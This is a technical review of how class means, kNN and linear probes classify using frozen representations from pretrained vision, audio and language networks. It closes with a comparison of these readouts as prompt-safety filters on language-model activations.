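Class means can classify well even when classes are widely spread, as they are in many pretrained networks, if most of the spread runs in directions that hardly affect which class scores highest. This is the case in DINOv3 ViT-7B, a vision network with about 7 billion weights that learned from images without labels. Its images typically lie 1.5 times as far from their class mean as the class mean lies from the average of all images, yet Avidan and colleagues used these class means to classify 85.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly across 1,000 classes.

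### Measuring spread along the class means

Avidan and colleagues studied 36 pretrained networks without changing their weights: 15 for vision, three for audio and 18 for language. The vision networks classified ImageNet pictures, and the audio networks classified 310 kinds of sound from web videos. For the language models, the classes were 320 common words in a collection of synthetic children's stories. Inflected forms of a word, such as "say" and "said", shared one class. Four of the language models are masked models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. The other 14 are autoregressive and predict the next word from the words before it.

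The researchers first rescaled every coordinate of the representations to have an average of zero and a variance of one, which puts the overall average at the origin. They then measured the radius of each class $k$:

$$R_k^2=\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

A radius above 1 means that the examples typically lie farther from their class mean than the class mean lies from the origin. The radius contains no information about direction, so they also measured the fraction of the variance that lies along the mean of each class $c$, where $\hat\mu_c$ is that mean scaled to unit length:

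$$\sigma_c^2=\frac{\text{average of }\big((h-\mu_k)\cdot\hat\mu_c\big)^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Their readout picks the class with the highest score $\hat\mu_c\cdot h$, so only the spread along the class means can change its answer.

### What evenly spread classes would predict

DINOv3 ViT-7B has 4,096-dimensional representations. If each class spread equally in every direction, a class with a radius of 1.5 times the length of its mean would have a standard deviation along any one direction of only $1.5/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.023$ times that length, and errors would be extremely rare.

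Avidan and colleagues worked this out exactly for $P$ classes in $N$ dimensions. They drew the class means at random with a variance of 1 in every direction, which gives them a length of about $\sqrt N$, and gave the examples a variance of $R^2$ in every direction around them. The score of the correct class is then $\sqrt N+Rz$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The score of each wrong class averages zero and has a variance of $R^2+1$, with $R^2$ coming from the spread and 1 from the chance overlap between two class means. The readout is right when all $P-1$ wrong scores are lower than the correct one, so its accuracy is

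$$\text{Acc}=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N+Rz}{\sqrt{R^2+1}}\right)^{P-1}\right]$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. For 1,000 classes, 4,096 dimensions and a radius of 1.5, the correct score is about 64 and the highest wrong score about 6. The radius would have to reach about 20 before the readout got half the images wrong.

The real classes of DINOv3 ViT-7B have radii between 0.4 and 4.3, so the formula predicts almost perfect accuracy for all of them. But accuracy drops steeply within this range and varies widely between classes of the same radius. The 89 classes with radii between 1.2 and 1.3 have accuracies from 61.8 to 99.6 per cent, whereas the formula allows differences of only 1 to 3 points. Since wide spread alone would cause almost no errors, the question is now why these errors occur.

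### Rotating the spread

To find the source of the errors, Avidan and colleagues rotated the examples of each class around their class mean, using a different random rotation $O_k$ for each class:

$$h'=\mu_k+O_k(h-\mu_k)$$

The rotation leaves the class means, the radii and the distances between examples of the same class unchanged. It also preserves the shape of each class, so a class that varied in only a few directions still varies in the same number of directions. It changes only where those directions point relative to the class means. After rotation, accuracy rose from 85.5 to 100 per cent in DINOv3 ViT-7B and was at least 99.9 per cent in 12 networks covering vision, audio and language.

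A class's spread evidently points towards other class means much more than it would by chance. In DINOv3 ViT-7B, the standard deviation along the mean of the hardest competing class averages 0.12 of the radius, nearly eight times the 0.016 expected for a random direction. The rotation requires knowing every image's true class, so it can diagnose errors but could not improve a working classifier. It also removes the spread along a class's own mean and along the other class means at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

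A second manipulation partly separates the two by enlarging the spread of each class until the class mean contributes almost nothing to an example's position. If classes were evenly spread, accuracy would fall to chance (0.1 per cent), but the accuracy of DINOv3 ViT-7B levelled off at 39.2 per cent. In 93 per cent of its classes, the examples vary more along their own class mean than along any other. In this limit, an example that deviates in the direction opposite its class mean will usually be misclassified. If deviations in both directions are equally common, accuracy can therefore hardly exceed 50 per cent, which makes 39.2 per cent high.

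### A few rivals cause most of the errors

Avidan and colleagues call class B a rival of class A if A's examples vary strongly along the direction of B's mean. For DINOv3 ViT-7B, they restricted the readout to the true class and its strongest rivals, which makes the task easier. Accuracy with six rivals was within 3 per cent of accuracy with all 1,000 classes, and with 37 rivals it was within 1 per cent.

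They also recorded which wrong class scored highest for each image. Each class has about 1,300 images, but on average only 67 other classes were ever the top competitor. About 14 of these covered 90 per cent of the images, and a single one covered more than half. Many competing classes look alike, such as the leopard and the jaguar, while others tend to appear in the same picture, such as the king crab and the plate. Competition is less concentrated in autoregressive language models. In the three listed, it took 32 to 36 of the 320 words to cover 90 per cent of the examples.

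Choosing rivals by the spread along their means works somewhat better than choosing them by the angle between the two class means. Across the 36 networks, coming within 1 per cent of full accuracy took a median of 54 rivals chosen by spread, compared with 87 chosen by angle. Coming within 5 per cent took 14 with either method.

### Predicting accuracy class by class

These measurements lead to a formula for the accuracy of each class. After dividing all scores by the length of the class's own mean, the correct class scores $1+R\sigma_k s_k$ and a rival scores $g_c+R\sigma_c s_c$. Here $g_c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two class means, and $s_k$ and $s_c$ are an example's deviations along them, scaled to have a variance of one. Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between $s_k$ and $s_c$. If the deviations are Gaussian, and those along different rivals are independent once $s_k$ is known,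 the accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}_k=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_{c}\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-g_c+R(\sigma_k-\rho_c\sigma_c)z}{R\sigma_c\sqrt{1-\rho_c^2}}\right)\right]$$

where the product runs over the rivals. Avidan and colleagues used 20 rivals, so the formula needs 62 measured numbers per class, however many dimensions the representation has.

The predicted accuracy was too high, averaging 73.4 per cent against a true figure of 67.2. Large deviations are more common in real representations than in a Gaussian distribution, and one large deviation towards a rival class is enough to cause an error. To compensate, the researchers multiplied every radius in a network by the same factor $\lambda$, fitted to that network's class accuracies. The factor ranged from 1.06 to 1.34 and was larger in networks with more extreme deviations (it correlated at 0.90 with a direct measure of them). With this correction,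 predicted accuracy averaged 67.7 per cent, and predicted and true class accuracies correlated at 0.95 on average.

Because $\lambda$ was fitted to the accuracies, the match in the averages is expected. The match across classes is much better evidence, since a single factor can't put hundreds of classes in the right order. But the other inputs come from the same labelled examples whose accuracy the formula describes, so the formula explains known results and doesn't forecast accuracy on new data.

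With only one rival, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{Acc}_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-g_c}{R\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_c^2-2\rho_c\sigma_k\sigma_c}}\right)$$

This version of the formula casts doubt on Avidan and colleagues' view that strong spread along a class's own mean is favourable. In the formula, increasing $\sigma_k$ lowers accuracy whenever $\sigma_k$ is above $\rho_c\sigma_c$, because more examples then have a low score for their own class. In DINOv3 ViT-7B, the classes whose own mean dominates do average 87.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.1 per cent for the others, but their advantage seems more likely to come from having less spread towards rivals.

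They also conclude that overlap between class means plays a minor role, because rotating the means as well made hardly any further difference. But they rotated the means after the first rotation had removed every error at the real radii. In the smallest Qwen3 language model, the average measurements for the hardest rival give an error rate of 17 per cent. If the two means were at right angles and nothing else changed, the error rate would be about 1 per cent. Overlap therefore seems to matter a good deal as long as the spread points towards rivals.

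### Larger models with wider classes

If tighter classes were the main reason some networks classify better than others, the radius should shrink as accuracy rises. Avidan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes within the DINOv3 and Qwen3 families. The table gives averages over classes, and the rival is the class with the largest spread along its mean.

| Network | Radius | Spread along rival's mean, as a fraction of the radius | Cosine with rival's mean | Accuracy (%) |
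|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 1.68 | 0.172 | 0.574 | 70.6 |
| DINOv3 ViT-H+ | 1.29 | 0.164 | 0.236 | 85.5 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 1.50 | 0.120 | 0.289 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.98 | 0.241 | 0.576 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.20 | 0.175 | 0.503 | 56.6 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the size of Qwen3, even though the radius grew overall. The one-rival formula, applied to averages over classes, shows how this is possible. The numerator $1-g_c$ rises from 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.50 in the largest because the class means overlap less. The denominator falls from 0.44 to 0.41 despite the larger radius because less of the spread affects the comparison. The predicted error rate against the hardest rival therefore falls from 17 to 11 per cent. These figures are rough because the classes differ widely, but the predicted improvement is consistent with the measured rise in accuracy.

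The radius is also a poor guide to accuracy across the layers of Qwen3-32B. Among the last seven layers, the final one has the smallest radius, 2.10, and the lowest accuracy, 47.0 per cent. The table gives the figure for layer 61 of 64, where class means work best, but the native head reads the final layer. In the DINOv3 vision transformers, by contrast, class means work best at the final layer.

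### How much a trained linear classifier adds

Avidan and colleagues also trained a linear support vector machine on 90 per cent of the examples and tested it on the rest. They used the same split for the class means.

| Type of network | Average advantage of the linear classifier (points) | Correlation of class accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 4.7 | 0.87 |
| Autoregressive language | 6.3 | 0.76 |
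| Audio | 8.8 | 0.82 |
| Masked language | 12.1 | 0.58 |

Among the vision networks, the gap differs greatly between training methods. It averaged 0.3 points for the three networks trained on labelled images, and on two of them the class means did slightly better. For the other 12, it averaged 5.8 points. This difference would be expected if training with labels brings networks closer to neural collapse. Among the DINOv3 transformers, the gap was 10.0 points for the smallest network and 3.0 for the largest.

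The researchers added both of the readouts being compared, and many of the vision networks have no native head for ImageNet. The comparison measures how much accuracy is lost by using class means, but not how often class means would agree with a network's own predictions.

The gap for masked language models has no explanation yet. A correlation of 0.58 means that differences in class-mean accuracy account for only about a third of the variation in the linear classifier's accuracy across words. The formula with rivals still predicts class-mean accuracy well in these models, with a correlation of 0.94, but it doesn't capture whatever else the linear classifier uses. Grammar may be part of the explanation. A masked model receives the words on both sides of the masked word, which often settle the tense of a verb. If "said" and "asked" are both shifted in the same direction from "say" and "ask",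 that shift widens every verb class, and a linear classifier could learn to ignore it. LDA corrects for spread that classes share, so it would be a simple test. If it closed most of the gap, shared spread would be the likely cause.

Even where the gap is large, class means succeed because of real structure in the representations. A rough calculation for DINOv3 ViT-7B shows why they do no better than chance with shuffled labels. After rescaling, the average squared length of a representation is 4,096. Averaging removes nearly everything that the images don't have in common, so the mean of 1,300 randomly chosen images has a squared length of about 4,096/1,300, or a length of about 1.8, and its direction is unrelated to a new image. The mean of a real class with a radius of 1.5 keeps what its images share, and its length is $\sqrt{4096/(1+1.5^2)}$, or about 35.

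### Signal and noise with a limited number of examples

The rival formula assumes that the class means are accurate. The theory of Sorscher and colleagues covers two classes, $a$ and $b$, whose means each come from $m$ examples. The error rate for class $a$ is $H(\text{SNR}_a)$, where the signal-to-noise ratio is, keeping only the leading terms,

$$\text{SNR}_a=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S+\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_b}{V_a}-1\right)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m\,n_a}+\frac{o_b}{m}+o_a}}$$

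The signal $S$ is the squared distance between the class means divided by $V_a$, the total variance of class $a$. The dimension $n_a$ is roughly the number of directions in which the class varies. The overlaps $o_a$ and $o_b$ measure how much each class varies along the line joining the means, on the same scale.

The term with $V_b/V_a$ is a bias against the wider class. When the means come from few examples, the wider class has the less accurate mean, which tends to lie farther from everything, including the class's own members. With one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, a ResNet-50 classified 87 per cent of the prairie gentian pictures correctly but only 44 per cent of the plumbago pictures. The bias and most of the noise disappear as $m$ grows. The overlap $o_a$ remains, and the error rate approaches the limit $H(D/2\sigma_\parallel)$ that the two parallel lines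 illustrated.

In both theories, the lasting errors therefore come from spread in particular directions. Avidan and colleagues extend the idea to many competing classes, while Sorscher and colleagues include the error added by estimating the means. The older theory also shows that variation in many directions helps when examples are scarce, because chance differences between individual examples then tend to cancel out.

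Similar accuracy can come from different combinations of these quantities. In the networks Sorscher and colleagues measured, the early layers mainly increased the dimension and reduced the overlap, and the last layers moved the class means apart. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the theory to brain scans. Differences in accuracy between regions of the visual cortex came from the distance between class means, whereas differences across most network layers came from the dimension.

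### Directional collapse without labels

A network that trains without labels has no direct reason to pull the examples of a class together. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, asked whether such networks still reduce the spread that matters for classification. For two classes whose means are a distance $d$ apart, they compared

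$$V=\frac{v_i+v_j}{d^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde V=\frac{\sigma_\parallel^2}{d^2}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the total variances of the classes and $\sigma_\parallel^2$ is the variance of one class along the line joining the means. They trained networks with four self-supervised methods on a subset of ImageNet for 1,000 passes. The directional measure $\tilde V$ fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 1/8 and 1/32. The ordinary measure $V$ fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while.

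When two class means have equal lengths, the one-rival formula depends only on $\tilde V$ and becomes $\Phi(1/(2\sqrt{\tilde V}))$. The DINOv3 ViT-7B averages for the hardest rival classes correspond to a $\tilde V$ of about 0.08, within the range that Luthra and colleagues found after training. The two studies describe much the same geometry, although one measures spread along each class mean and the other measures it along the line between two means.

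They differ in what they assume about the shape of the spread. Luthra and colleagues prove that, with accurately known means, the error rate for one pair of classes is at most

$$\frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V}$$

whatever the distribution. For $\tilde V=1/32$ this allows an error rate of 11 per cent, while a Gaussian class would have one of 0.2 per cent. The bound can't be improved using the variance alone, because a class with a few examples exactly at the boundary and all the others slightly on the safe side of their mean reaches it. The extreme deviations that Avidan and colleagues found lie somewhere between these cases, which is why their formula needs a correction that the variances can't supply.

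Luthra and colleagues also offer a reason for the wide spread that remains. Suppose pictures vary independently in shape and size. If the direction that separates shapes overlapped with the one that separates sizes, differences in size would spread each shape class along the direction that separates it from other shapes. With two equally common shapes, two equally common sizes and equal distances between the means, the cosine between the directions is at most $2\sqrt{\tilde V}$. For $\tilde V=1/32$, the cosine is at most 0.35, so the angle is at least 69 degrees.

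In experiments on synthetic pictures that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the directions for these properties became nearly perpendicular during self-supervised training. Some of what looks like noise within a class may therefore be information about other properties, encoded in directions that have little effect on the class boundary. However, the proof assumes that the properties are independent, and many properties of natural images are not.

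### How many classes a linear boundary can separate

Manifold capacity theory asks a different question about spread-out classes. It treats the examples of each class as one object, a manifold, and divides the classes at random into two groups. The capacity is the largest number of classes per dimension for which a linear boundary can usually separate the groups. If every class is a single point, Cover's theorem gives a capacity of 2. For classes that extend in many directions, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the approximation

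$$\alpha=\frac{1+R_M^{-2}}{D_M}$$

With a radius $R_M$ of 1 and a dimension $D_M$ of 20, the capacity is 0.1, so a 2,048-dimensional representation could hold about 205 separable classes. Doubling the radius reduces the number of classes to 128.

These quantities differ from the radius and dimension in the other theories. A separating boundary depends on one anchor point in each class, much as a support vector machine depends on its support vectors. Capacity theory measures the spread of the anchor points over many random groupings, so the examples near the boundaries count most, whereas class means depend on all examples equally.

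The two approaches can therefore give opposite results. The two parallel lines are perfectly separable, but their means classify badly. Conversely, a few outliers can make perfect separation impossible while the class means still classify almost everything correctly. Li and colleagues point out that when classes vary along more dimensions, capacity falls but learning from few examples gets easier.

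In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image networks with different settings that produced nearly the same accuracy on the original classes. The networks whose classes had a lower effective dimension tended to do worse when a new linear classifier had to learn classes absent from training.

According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), early versions of capacity theory assumed that the positions and directions of different classes were unrelated, or related only in a simple Gaussian way. Chou and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring real classes directly. They project the representations onto random subspaces and find the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes stay separable at least half the time.

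*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) models correlations between class centres, between the directions of spread, and between centres and directions with separate terms. The last kind closely matches what Avidan and colleagues removed by rotation and found to be the main source of errors for class means. Capacity theorists, by contrast, have usually treated such correlations as a correction to a random arrangement.

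### Clusters found without labels

All of these measures need labels to define the classes. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, looked for clusters without them. The method estimates the density of representations around each image and treats each density peak as a cluster if a clear enough dip separates it from the others. Doimo applied it to 90,000 images from 300 ImageNet classes and used the labels only afterwards, to measure how well the clusters matched the classes. The measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

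In a ResNet152, the accuracy of linear probes rose almost steadily through the network. The clusters barely matched the classes until the last few layers, where the index of agreement rose from 0.02 at layer 145 to 0.4 at layer 151 and about 0.6 at the output. A coarser division into animals and objects appeared earlier, around layer 97. The classes thus become increasingly linearly separable over more than a hundred layers before they form separate clusters.

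A linear probe can divide the data even where the density is uniform, because the labels determine where it puts the boundary. Class means share this advantage because they are also computed from the labels. In the 100-dimensional example with means at +1 and −1, the two classes form a single peak, because two equal Gaussian clusters have separate peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The class means still classify 84 per cent of the examples correctly.

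A low index doesn't always mean that classes are mixed together. In the last layer of a vision transformer, Doimo found about 605 clusters for the 300 classes. Most images were in clusters where a single class made up 86 to 88 per cent of the members, but the index was only about 0.55 because classes were split across several clusters. In iGPT, an image generator trained without labels, the index was close to zero at every layer. But around layer 20, about 35 per cent of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, so the network had brought similar images together without forming a separate cluster for each class.

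## Which readout works best with few labels or changed data?

People also use readouts to get predictions from a frozen network that has no suitable head. With plenty of labels, a trained linear probe is usually the most accurate. Class means match it when labels are scarce and sometimes do better when new inputs differ from the labelled ones.

### Full labelled datasets

A network trained without labels has no classification head for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so researchers usually test it with a kNN readout, a linear probe or both. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers on ImageNet with two methods that need no labels. The first, masked autoencoding, trains the network to fill in hidden patches of a picture. The second, DINOv3, trains it, among other things, to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

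| Network | kNN accuracy (%) | Linear probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-L | 31.40 | 60.28 |
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-H | 36.59 | 66.25 |
| DINOv3 method, ViT-L | 82.17 | 83.40 |

The linear probe beats kNN by about 29 points on the masked autoencoders and by one point on the DINOv3 network. The masked autoencoders' representations evidently contain much class information, but the distances between them mostly depend on other things. That makes sense, since filling in a masked patch requires details of colour, texture and position that have little to do with the class.

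On the 7-billion-weight DINOv3 network, kNN scores about three points lower than a linear probe. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 84.6 per cent for kNN and 87.2 for a linear probe after a shortened training run, and 88.4 for a linear probe on the finished network. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, measured 85.4 per cent for kNN on the finished network, almost the same as the 85.5 per cent that Avidan and colleagues got from class means. These comparisons are rough because image size affects accuracy. The 88.4 per cent comes from images 512 pixels wide, and Ranzinger and colleagues found that the kNN accuracy of DINOv3 networks falls above about 256 pixels.

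Their own network, C-RADIOv4-H, reaches 86.6 per cent with kNN and has less than a tenth as many weights. It learned by imitating DINOv3, SigLIP2 and a third network. SigLIP2 had learned from pictures paired with text, so C-RADIOv4-H is not a purely self-supervised successor to DINOv3. SigLIP2 alone scores 86.4 per cent.

The choice of readout can change which network looks better. When the DINOv3 researchers replaced raw web images with a selection balanced by clustering, linear-probe accuracy rose from 84.8 to 85.4 per cent, but kNN accuracy fell from 80.1 to 79.4. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found a larger reversal when they grew networks by starting with a few layers and inserting copies of them during training. One way of growing the larger masked autoencoder raised its linear-probe accuracy from 66.25 to 68.05 per cent and lowered its kNN accuracy from 36.59 to 34.60.

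Such reversals matter partly because neither readout is clearly the better guide to performance on other datasets. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 self-supervised networks by their ImageNet accuracy under kNN, linear probing and fine-tuning (which also retrains the layers beneath the head), then compared these rankings with results on eleven other datasets. Linear probing predicted the other results best on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but kNN was practically as good at 0.84. The two readouts ranked the networks almost identically on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.99. This is consistent with the reversals above, because the 26 networks differed much more in quality than two versions of the same network do.

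The 0.99 holds only after normalising the representations. Normalisation made little difference to some networks but greatly improved the results of others, especially those trained by filling in hidden patches. A kNN readout is sensitive to scale because a coordinate with a large range dominates the distances, even if it is unrelated to the class. Differences in scale between coordinates could therefore explain part of the 29-point gap for masked autoencoders.

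Marks and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 10 per cent of the ImageNet labels was a better predictor than either readout of how well a network performs after fine-tuning on a new dataset. They suggest this is partly because the new datasets are smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet. They tested only two network designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and didn't include class means.

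### Few labels

With one labelled example in each of two classes, the choice of readout hardly matters. The widest-margin linear boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the two examples, so it gives the same answers as kNN and class means.

With more examples, a linear classifier can also learn the shape of the classes, but it needs a lot of data to do so. The effect is easy to calculate for LDA. Take two equally common, round Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, with means $D$ standard deviations apart and $m$ examples each. The approximate error rates are

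$$\text{class means: } H\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{D^2+2d/m}}\right)\qquad \text{LDA: } H\!\left(\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{2m}}\cdot\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{D^2+2d/m}}\right)$$

The extra factor in the second formula comes from estimating the covariance. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions and means 6 standard deviations apart, 600 examples per class give an error rate of 0.2 per cent for class means and 12 per cent for LDA. With 5,000 examples per class, the difference almost disappears (0.14 against 0.23 per cent). If the classes are elongated, LDA's error rate stays the same as long as $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the means, but class means can do far worse. So the number of labels a fitted boundary needs to outperform class means depends on how elongated the classes are.

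A linear probe can avoid most of this cost if its weights carry a strong penalty. Suppose a logistic probe separates two classes of $m$ examples, labelled $y_i=1$ and $y_i=0$, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. At the optimum

$$\lambda w=\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,h_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to the first class. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights are close to zero and every $p_i$ is close to one half, so

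$$\lambda w\approx\frac{m}{2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

A strongly penalised linear probe points in the same direction as the prototype readout, along the difference between the class means. Weakening the penalty makes the probe depend more on examples near the boundary. The prototype readout is therefore one end of a range of linear probes, and someone with few labels can choose among them by testing several penalties on held-out examples. With only five labels per class, there are hardly any examples to hold out, and the prototype readout has the advantage of needing no tuning.

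Weight imprinting uses class means as the weights of a new head. Qi and colleagues introduced it in 2018, scaling each mean to unit length. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (Westerhoff, Atefi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results since then. Qi and colleagues found that, with up to 20 examples, imprinting followed by fine-tuning did better than the methods they compared it with, including nearest neighbours. A 2021 study of chest X-rays for COVID-19 found that imprinting beat joint gradient training of all the classes when only a few images were available. The X-ray result is more direct evidence for class means as a finished classifier, since Qi and colleagues fine-tuned theirs.

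In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues across 48 combinations of networks and tasks, scaling the class means to unit length raised the dot product's average accuracy from 83.3 to 86.8 per cent. This fits the plain dot product's bias towards classes with long means.

### Classes that arrive over time

Some classifiers have to learn new classes after they are already in use, often without keeping the old examples. Class means suit this well, since a new class needs only one new average and an existing mean of $N$ examples can take in another example $h$ exactly:

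$$\mu_c\leftarrow\mu_c+\frac{h-\mu_c}{N+1}$$

The result doesn't depend on the order in which the examples arrive.

A linear head trained by gradient descent does depend on the order of its training data. If it trains on an example $h$ of a new class, the weight vector of every old class $c$ changes by $-\eta\,p_c h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_c$ is the head's probability for class $c$. Each step lowers the old classes' scores for similar inputs. Without old-class examples to raise those scores again, the head assigns more and more old-class inputs to the new classes, even though the layers beneath it are frozen.

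According to Westerhoff and colleagues, Janson and colleagues showed in 2022 that class means on a frozen network perform well on benchmarks of this kind, even against much more complex methods. Prabhu and colleagues reported in 2023 that an approximate kNN readout beats existing methods when there is room to store all the data. Class means therefore seem most attractive when memory is limited.

A linear head can also be fitted by least squares instead of gradient descent. This requires only the sum of the representations in each class and the sum of the products $h_ih_i^\top$ over all examples. Both sums can be updated one example at a time, so the fitted head, like class means, doesn't depend on the order of the examples. For ResNet-50, the second sum takes about as much memory as the prototypes of 1,000 classes. On a frozen network with many classes, class means therefore don't save much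 memory compared with a properly fitted linear head.

The comparison changes if the network keeps learning, because its representations shift and the stored averages become out of date. Rebuffi and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by saving some examples from each class and assigning each input to the class whose saved examples had the nearest mean.

### Several prototypes per class

Using a single mean per class can fail when a class is made of several clusters, as it did in the XOR layout. Westerhoff and colleagues tested how much additional prototypes help in practice by applying four image networks trained on ImageNet to twelve tasks made from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. To get several prototypes per class, they ran k-means clustering within each class and used the cluster averages. Each input is assigned to the class of the prototype with which it has the highest dot product,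 after scaling to unit length.

| Readout | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 random examples per class | 82.1 |
| One mean per class | 86.8 |
| 20 central examples per class (k-medoids) | 87.0 |
| 20 k-means averages per class | 91.1 |
| kNN over all examples (k = 5) | 93.7 |
| Least-squares linear head | 94.5 |

Twenty cluster averages beat one mean by more than four points and come within three points of a kNN readout that stores about 6,000 examples per class. Twenty actual examples do no better than one mean, even when the clustering method picks central ones. Averaging seems to account for much of the benefit, as it did in the example with high-dimensional noise.

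The need for averaging also explains why using several prototypes per class takes more labels. With 50 examples in a class, each of five prototypes is an average of only ten. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, several prototypes began to perform better at roughly 50 labelled examples per class, and on CIFAR-10 the advantage became clear at around 200.

To link the benefit to clusters, the researchers built classes with a known number of clusters. They merged $d$ ImageNet classes under each of ten labels, for $d$ from 1 to 10, and varied the number of prototypes per label. In all four networks, accuracy peaked when that number equalled $d$. This is a favourable case because the networks had learned the original ImageNet classes with labels, and each class was already a fairly tight cluster.

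They also compared the benefit with a measure of neural collapse,

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}\right)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within the classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $+$ marks a pseudoinverse. The measure is close to zero for the original ImageNet classes and rises steadily as more of them share a label. Across networks and datasets, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the gain from using five prototypes instead of one. The gain became substantial when the measure was above about 1. Someone choosing between one prototype and several could therefore calculate it first, although trying both on held-out examples would answer the question more directly.

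Adding prototypes can improve accuracy even when a class has no separate clusters. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, each line is a single elongated class, and $\mathcal{NC}_1$ is 4.6. One mean per class classifies 24 of the 42 points correctly. Six evenly spaced prototypes on each line would classify all 42 correctly, because every point would be closer to a prototype on its own line than to any prototype on the other.

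The least-squares head suggests that elongated classes matter in real data too. It has only one weight vector per class, so its boundaries are flat, yet it is 3.5 points more accurate than 20 prototypes. Most of what a single mean gets wrong on these tasks must therefore be fixable with a better-placed linear boundary. Westerhoff and colleagues call this head an oracle and don't count it as a competitor, since it uses information from all classes together. That restriction makes sense when classes arrive separately and there is no room to store a covariance matrix. Otherwise the linear head is the better choice. (They did find that several least-squares vectors per class can improve on one, particularly for data with high $\mathcal{NC}_1$, so some of the classes probably do have several clusters.)

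### Changed data

In the comparisons above, the test examples resemble the labelled ones. A language model's safety filter usually has to classify prompts that differ from its labelled examples, because people keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared readouts under this kind of change. It used seven collections of prompts labelled safe or unsafe and nine instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion weights.

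For each prompt they took the representation of its last token at every layer, before the model wrote any reply. They then measured on which side of a boundary the prompt lies, and how far from it, in three ways:

- The class-mean margin is the distance to the mean of the unsafe prompts minus the distance to the mean of the safe ones.
- The kNN margin is the same difference for the average cosine distances to the eight nearest unsafe and the eight nearest safe prompts.
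- The linear margin is the score of a logistic regression fitted at that layer.

Another logistic regression combines 13 summaries of each margin across the layers, such as its value at the last layer and the share of layers in which the prompt is on the unsafe side. So even the class-mean version has some fitted weights, and its results may not hold for a nearest-mean rule used alone at one layer.

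The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a more unsafe score than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.5 by chance. The ordinary test used new prompts from the same seven collections. In the harder tests, Sim and Park trained on six collections and tested on the remaining one. They chose BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF in advance as the most demanding collections. These three contain real users' messages, human labels and preference data.

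| Margin | Ordinary test | Average over all seven held-out collections | Average over the three hardest | Unsafe prompts caught in the three hardest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 37.5 |
| kNN | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 | 20.2 |
| Linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 33.8 |

The last column gives the share of unsafe prompts caught at a threshold that flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. This matters more than AUROC to someone running a filter, who has to avoid blocking many harmless requests. By this standard, none of the readouts is good enough to rely on.

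Class means are clearly the worst of the three readouts on familiar data, but they are the best on the three hardest collections, though only by 0.012 over the linear boundary. The kNN margin falls furthest on these collections, probably because an unfamiliar prompt may have no close neighbours of either class, in which case its nearest stored prompts depend on incidental similarities in topic or wording.

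Sim and Park conclude that class means are more stable on the hardest data, but their results for individual collections make this conclusion look less general. Those results are for a related pair of methods that each fit a logistic regression to one score per layer. One method takes its scores from projections onto the line between the class means, and the other takes them from linear boundaries.

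| Held-out collection | Class-mean projections | Linear boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| ToxicChat | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.889 | 0.889 |

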